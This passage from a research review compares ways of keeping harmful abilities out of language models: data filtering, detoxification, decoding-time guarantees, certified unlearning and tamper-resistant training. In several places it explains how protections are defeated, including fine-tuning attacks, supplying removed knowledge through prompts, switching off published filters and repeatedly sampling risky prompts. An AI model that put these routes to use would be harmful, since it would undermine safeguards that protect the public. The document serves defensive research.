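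The results probably differ partly because the studies used different tests to decide when an attacked model had caught up with an unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford and the DETER study both measured how well a model predicts PubMed papers. Their unfiltered models had learned from educational web pages, so an attacked model may catch up after a little practice with the style of medical papers, before it has learned much medicine. Filtering did better when Shilov and colleagues tested on Wikipedia articles, which the unfiltered model could already imitate, and when O'Brien and colleagues asked about facts. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the studies also differ in model size, subject and filter. If it is right, the larger estimates of filtering's benefit are more relevant, because an attacker needs facts, not the style of a medical journal.

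### What filtering costs

Filtering the training data adds little to the cost of training a model, but a developer who wasn't already planning to train one has to pay for the whole run. The pre-training runs for *Deep Ignorance* were part of a computing contract worth $476,000, and those models are small by current standards. Filtering can't remove knowledge from an existing model, so a developer who finds a gap in the filter after training has to train again or fall back on unlearning.

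Keeping harmful knowledge out of training also keeps out legitimate knowledge. A random sample of the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist includes "microcephaly", "memory b cells" and "immunosuppressive therapies", all of which a medical student would need to read about. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) warns that permanently removing all harmful content may remove too many of a model's abilities. The benchmarks in *Deep Ignorance* showed little sign of this, but they contain few questions on the subjects closest to the removed ones. Roland and colleagues point out that if a harmful subject is thoroughly mixed up with useful ones, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly.

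It is also unclear how well filtering works in much larger models. The largest model in any of these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, compared with 117 billion for the larger gpt-oss model. The trend so far is encouraging, since filtering became more effective as models grew in both the token-filtering and GRAM experiments. But Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few texts that slip through, or from a few examples in a prompt. Most of the experiments also removed ordinary medicine or biology, so they provide little direct evidence about weapons knowledge.

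### Why toxicity is different

Filtering works much less well for toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried to detoxify each model. The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Steering shifts the model's internal values away from toxicity during generation, and DPO is the preference training that served as a baseline for REPO.

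| | Clean text only | 10% of data from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic at first, but after either steering or further training it was less toxic than the model trained without that data. Li and colleagues found that it represented toxicity more distinctly, which makes toxicity easier for both methods to target. The benefit of steering began to shrink once toxic text made up more than about 10% of the training data.

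O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works better against precise knowledge than against propensities such as abusiveness. A fact about a virus appears in only a few documents, so deleting them can keep it out of the model. Abuse takes no precise knowledge, and a model can pick up insults from novels, news reports and arguments in otherwise harmless text, so no filter will find them all. O'Brien and colleagues also tested another team's models, which were trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

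Refusal training shows the same difference. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions, and the model trained with placeholders refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary requests more often. They think that model learns this easily because medical words are the ones that never appeared in its training data. A model trained without toxic documents has still encountered most of the words in an insult in other contexts, so it cannot recognize insults by whether their words are unfamiliar.

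Keeping toxic text in an open-weight model's training data is risky because a user who switches off the steering gets a model that is more toxic than one trained on clean text. DPO lasts longer than steering, but in the REPO experiments a little further training undid part of its benefit. Li and colleagues did not test how fine-tuning affects their detoxified models.

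## What can each approach guarantee?

Neither approach can guarantee that a model will never produce harmful text. They can offer proofs, which hold in every case their assumptions cover, or measurements of how often a method failed in a test or how much work it took to undo a safeguard. Decoding-time control has some proofs about what a system will write, which hold as long as someone keeps the control running. Weight-level removal has proofs about the influence of training data, but only measurements of what the model can still write or relearn.

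### Banning tokens and reweighting them

A program can ban a token by setting its logit to minus infinity just before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the token's probability is exactly zero and the program never samples it, whatever the prompt. This follows from the formula, so it doesn't need testing.

The guarantee applies to tokens rather than to what the text means. Vocabularies also contain single letters and short pieces of words, so a model can spell out a word even if the program bans that word's token. A stricter program could block every spelling, but the model could still express the same insult in other words. A fixed list also cannot deal with words like "her", whose effect depends on the sentence.

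GeDi and DExperts mostly change probabilities without making them zero. The softmax turns every finite logit into a positive probability, so any token these methods don't remove can still appear. In the earlier example, DExperts cut the probability of "her" from 0.50 to 0.07 at α = 2. At α = 10 it would still be about 1.5 in a million, and such a strong correction would probably ruin the rest of the text. Both methods also remove some tokens entirely, but these don't reliably include the harmful ones.

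### How often does DExperts still fail?

With DExperts, 12.8% of the test prompts led to at least one toxic text in 25. Suppose every text has the same chance p of being toxic, whatever the prompt. Then

1 − (1 − p)^25 = 0.128

p = 1 − 0.872^(1/25) ≈ 0.0055

With DExperts, about 0.55% of texts would be toxic. The same calculation for plain GPT-2, which scored 52.0%, gives about 2.9%. A service that generated a million such texts a day would produce roughly 5,500 toxic ones with DExperts and 29,000 without it.

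Real prompts differ in risk, and assuming that they are all equally risky gives the lowest average rate of toxic texts that fits the score. A prompt counts once toward the score whether one of its 25 texts is toxic or all of them are, so the score can stay low even when a few prompts produce many toxic texts. Suppose one prompt in five is risky and the rest never produce toxic text. The risky prompts would need a rate of 4.0% per text to produce the same score, for an average of 0.8% over all prompts. At the extreme, 12.8% of prompts would produce toxic text every time and the others never would, for an average of 12.8%.

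The score for DExperts is therefore consistent with any average rate from 0.55% to 12.8%, and the score for GPT-2 with any from 2.9% to 52%. These ranges overlap, so the scores alone don't prove that DExperts lowered the rate per text. The human raters' comparisons of single texts are some independent evidence that it did.

Someone who wants abusive text can also pick the riskiest prompts and keep trying. If 4% of attempts produce toxic text, 100 attempts have a 98% chance of producing it at least once.

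### Proofs for decoding

Researchers have proved guarantees for decoding that are stronger than what a ban on tokens provides. These proofs all assume that whoever runs the model also runs the protected decoder.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives each answer a safety budget. A cost function scores the answer as the program writes it, and the program subtracts the costs from the budget. The method assigns an infinite cost to any answer that uses up the budget. If at least one way of choosing tokens has a finite expected cost under this rule, the one with the lowest expected cost stays within the budget "almost surely", meaning with probability one.

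Besides control of the decoder, the theorem assumes that an acceptable answer exists and that the cost function recognises harm correctly, since "safe" only means that the total cost stays within the budget. It also assumes that the program finds the best way of choosing tokens, which would take far too much computation. InferenceGuard, the practical version, instead samples a limited number of continuations and can use a small network to predict which will turn out well.

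InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers within the budget on Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, so about 9% failed even by the method's own cost function. On Beaver-7B-v3, which has safety training, 100% passed. Even if all 3,400 test prompts passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,100, at 95% confidence. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks for later work.

A different proof covers hostile prompts but applies to narrow products, such as a health chatbot that should not help with tax fraud however the user words the request. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, add a small "guide" model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The main model writes a complete answer, and their method, VALID, accepts it only if

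L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

L(y | x) is the main model's probability of answer y to prompt x, G(y) is the guide's probability of the same text, and N is its length in tokens. The setting k determines how far the two may differ. If VALID rejects T answers in a row, it declines to respond. For every possible prompt, the system's probability of giving answer y is then at most

T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The proof works because the guide doesn't take the prompt as input, so rewording the prompt can't raise G(y). Suppose an off-topic answer has 20 tokens, the guide gives them an average probability of 1 in 1,024, and k is 6. With one attempt, the limit on the answer's probability is 2^(120 − 200), or about 8 in 10^25. If the guide's average is 1 in 16, the limit is 2^40, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

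This bound applies to one exact text at a time. If the probability of producing each of a million forbidden answers is at most one in a billion, the bound on producing any of them is one in a thousand. Nobody can list all the ways to word a forbidden answer, so Emde and colleagues certify their systems against a finite set of examples. The method also checks whether an answer is on topic, not whether it is harmful, so a guide trained on medical text might rate a hazardous biology answer as on topic.

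Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid having to define harm by comparing several models. The program picks one of k models at random and has it write an answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give the answer) / (average of all k probabilities)

and gives up after R failed rounds. Suppose there are three models, s is 2, and someone has tampered with one of them. If the tampered model gives a harmful text a probability of 0.3 and the other two give it 0.001, the program accepts it only about 1% of the time. The overall risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If those have an average risk of one in a million and R is 10, the limit is one in 100,000.

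The limit holds for any definition of an unsafe answer, and the operator doesn't need to know which models are safe. But the limit is of little use if too few models are safe. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against a flaw planted in one model than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models. Two good language models may also assign very different probabilities to the same long answer, and the program will then often decline to respond. The experiments used artificial distributions and image generators, so they don't show how often this would happen with a chatbot.

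### Retraining as the reference standard

For weight-level removal, the usual standard is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) gives the formal definition of certified unlearning, which measures other methods against this standard. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. For every set S of possible models, certified unlearning requires

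Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning and retraining produce the same distribution of models. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, any outcome is at most 10.5% more likely after unlearning than after retraining.

Retraining guarantees only that the deleted data had no influence on the weights, and the model may still be able to write the deleted text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete about 40% of the passages.

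Some of the passages had near-duplicates in the remaining data, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the passage. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. So even the reference standard depends on finding every relevant text, including texts that look different from the ones on the list.

### Do the proofs reach large language models?

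Most proofs for approximate unlearning apply to much simpler models, whose loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Retraining would end at that point, and the steepness of the loss shows how far away the unlearned model can be:

distance to the retrained model ≤ g / μ

If the loss is shaped like a single bowl, the unlearned weights are within g/μ of those that retraining on the remaining data would give. Here g is the size of the gradient at the unlearned weights, calculated on the remaining data, and μ is a lower limit on how sharply the bowl curves. If g is 0.001 and μ is 0.5, the distance is at most 0.002. A language model's loss has many valleys, so a small gradient doesn't show that the model is near the one retraining would have produced.

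Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, come closer to certifying large models by keeping the internal values of a 3-billion-parameter model fixed and certifying only a simple regression trained on top of them. Their certificate covers data deleted from the regression, but not anything the large model learned before. They also note that most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while software rounds its numbers, so after a series of deletions an updated model can perfectly solve the equation stored in the computer and still be too far from the retrained model.

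Some unlearning methods for more complicated networks also come with proofs. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, these methods typically add random noise during fine-tuning until it blurs the difference between the unlearned model and a retrained one. But Bogen and colleagues found that nearly all methods with such proofs were made for models that sort inputs into fixed categories and don't carry over directly to models that generate text. RMU and the other approximate methods tested on hazardous knowledge have no such proof.

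Exact deletion has been achieved in real language models, at least for data added in later training. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) recorded the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates while training existing models further. To delete some examples, the program loads a copy of the model saved before it first saw them, then repeats the recorded training with those examples replaced by blanks that have no effect. On Pythia 2.8B, all 2,775,208,960 weights matched those from a separate run without the deleted examples.

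The developer has to plan for this method before training, because the record it needs can't be reconstructed afterward. It can also be expensive, because the program has to repeat nearly all of the run if the deleted examples are scattered across it. The match shows that the deleted examples did not influence the later training, but it doesn't establish what the model can or can't write.

### What a measured cost of undoing promises

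Tamper resistance is the effort an attacker needs to restore harmful abilities removed from a model's weights, and researchers have measured it only up to some limit. A model that is still near chance after 500 steps of 26 different attacks might fail at step 501 or under a 27th attack.

A small change in the attack can greatly affect how well a protection holds up. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked a version of Llama 3.1 8B protected with TAR. In one configuration, the model's accuracy on biosecurity questions was only 30.7% after 510 training steps. Changing a single training setting brought it to 60.9% after about 126 steps.

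In February 2026 the same researchers wrote that no existing defence against fine-tuning had a theoretical guarantee. They developed a defence that provably slows training by someone who isn't trying to get around it, which could help prevent accidental damage to safeguards. But they also proved that an attacker who knows enough can defeat this defence and a broad class of similar ones, using resources that grow only in proportion to the model's size.

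*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) presents a theorem that an unlearned model will resist relearning for a given number of fine-tuning steps if its safety margin is larger than the most those steps could change it. In tests on models with 1 billion parameters, the margin was not large enough under worst-case assumptions, so the theorem could not guarantee that they would resist.

Removing information from a model does not guarantee slow relearning either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can give identical outputs and contain equally little information about a subject, but learn it at different speeds. The speed depends on how the outputs respond to changes in the weights, which a measure of information doesn't capture. The paper also constructs an artificial model that contains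 no information about a task but learns it in one step.

Rosati and colleagues also re-examined data filtering by attacking the *Deep Ignorance* models for 293 steps. The unfiltered model reached 68.9% accuracy on the biosecurity questions used in the attack, compared with 58.5% for the filtered one. But after a preparatory step that took little compute and left its outputs unchanged, the filtered model reached 69.3%. The researchers suggest that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance.

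Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. On questions not used in the attack, the filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, but the gap is uncertain because each was run only three times. The attack also used far fewer steps than the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues used. Still, the result weakens the case for filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, because the large advantage measured there may not hold against an attacker who prepares the model first.

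### Removal does not ensure suppression

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data and suppressing outputs are separate goals, and that achieving one does not achieve the other. If a law requires a company to delete someone's data from a model, blocking answers about that person may not be enough, because the data still influence the weights. An output filter may even need to keep the information to recognise what to block.

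Removal can fail to suppress an output because models generalise. A model can produce a phone number that was not in its training data because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about weapons. A high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but removing all of high-school chemistry would remove far more than the dangerous knowledge.

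A user can also put the missing knowledge back through the prompt, which *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) calls "ununlearning". In the paper's example, a developer removes everything about tigers from a model. The model still knows what cats and stripes are, so a user can describe a tiger as a big, striped cat and then ask questions about tigers. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove knowledge of stripes, which the model needs to understand zebras.

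Better unlearning can't solve this problem, because a model that never read about tigers has the same weakness. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter prompts and answers. The experiment with filtered models supports this conclusion, because those models answered questions about biological threats from a supplied abstract. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also describes even successful unlearning as insufficient for models that learn well from their prompts.

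### How builders of removal methods can reply

One reply is that this criticism holds unlearning to the wrong standard. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing everything of the kind those examples represent. On this view, a model that can still complete a near-duplicate of a deleted passage has only been untrained, so its ability to complete the passage is not evidence that unlearning fails.

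*Position* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite vocabulary, reserving "machine unlearning" for the deletion of specified data. Under either vocabulary, researchers would have to state which goal they are testing. The broader goal still requires someone to decide where to stop, such as whether introductory virology is the same kind of text as a paper on a dangerous virus. The proofs about deleted data don't help with that decision.

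A stronger reply is that users must already have the knowledge to put it in a prompt. Someone who already has the right research paper gains less from the model than someone who can simply ask it for the information. Having to find the information first could be a real obstacle when it is secret, scattered or hard to recognise as important.

Removing knowledge from a model's weights is a smaller obstacle when the information is published, especially if the model can search the web by itself. Bogen and colleagues point out that the model can also explain a document that the user has but doesn't understand. Human experts find better answers online than novices do, so a model that knows nothing about a subject might also search less well. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

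A weight-level method need not fail against ununlearning, in which someone supplies the removed knowledge in the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking suppressed knowledge supplied this way. But this protection did not survive fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues consider defending open-weight models against both ununlearning and fine-tuning still unsolved.

Bogen and colleagues' argument therefore refutes the view that removal guarantees what a model will not output, but it is a much weaker reason not to remove anything. They accept that removal can make some outputs less likely, and a model is safer if an attacker has to find and supply the hard parts than if the model supplies them.

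### What combining the approaches adds

The table lists what each approach can guarantee and what would end the protection. For retraining, replay and filtering, the proof about the deleted data still holds after release, but the hoped-for safety may not last.

| Approach | What is proved | What is only measured | Who must cooperate | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banning tokens | Banned tokens never appear | How much harmful meaning remains | Whoever runs the decoder | Switching it off; other wording |
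| GeDi and DExperts | No limit on harmful text | Toxicity on the test prompts | Whoever runs the decoder | Switching it off; riskier prompts |
| InferenceGuard | The ideal version keeps within its safety budget | How often the practical version does | Whoever runs the decoder | Switching it off; a cost function that misses harm |
| VALID | A limit on the probability of any given text, for every prompt | How many good answers it rejects | Whoever runs the decoder | Running the main model alone |
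| Consensus sampling | Risk is at most R times that of the s safest models | How often it declines to answer | Whoever runs the models together | Too few safe models; running one alone |
| Retraining or exact replay | The deleted data had no influence on the training covered | What the model can still write | The developer, during training | Related texts that the deletion missed |
| Unlearning, such as RMU | Nothing yet for large language models | Loss of hazardous knowledge | The developer, before release | Fine-tuning; information in the prompt |
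| Tamper-resistant training, such as TAR | No minimum cost for an informed attacker | Fine-tuning steps withstood | The developer, before release | A longer or different attack |
| Data filtering | The deleted texts had no influence | Fine-tuning steps withstood | The developer, before training | Fine-tuning; information in the prompt |

For a closed model, each approach can stop some attacks that the other misses. Unlearning or filtering leaves less for a jailbreak to extract, and a classifier can catch prompts that try to supply the missing knowledge. If the model would give a useful answer to 10% of hazardous requests and the classifier misses 10% of hazardous requests, then 1% get a useful answer when the failures are independent, but 10% do when the same requests defeat both. The developer therefore has to test the combination rather than multiply the two rates.

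A closed model also allows tiered access, in which only approved specialists use the unrestricted model, as *The WMDP Benchmark* suggests. Removing too much then does less harm, because virologists can still use the unrestricted model if introductory virology is taken out along with the dangerous parts. The protection depends on checking who the specialists are, watching for stolen accounts and keeping the unrestricted weights secret.

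Combining output controls with removing harm from the weights adds less when the weights are public, because only honest users will keep a published filter or decoder running. Against hostile users, the developer has to rely on combining methods that shape the weights, such as training-data filtering and circuit breaking. Even that pair failed when attackers fine-tuned the model and also supplied an abstract in the prompt.

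Tiered access can still work if the developer publishes only the restricted model and keeps the unrestricted one on its own servers. GRAM's removable modules would reduce the training this requires, since one run produces both versions. However, attackers can study the published model for weaknesses that a similar closed model may share, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. And if the developer instead sends the unrestricted weights to approved users, a single leaked copy ends the restriction for everyone.
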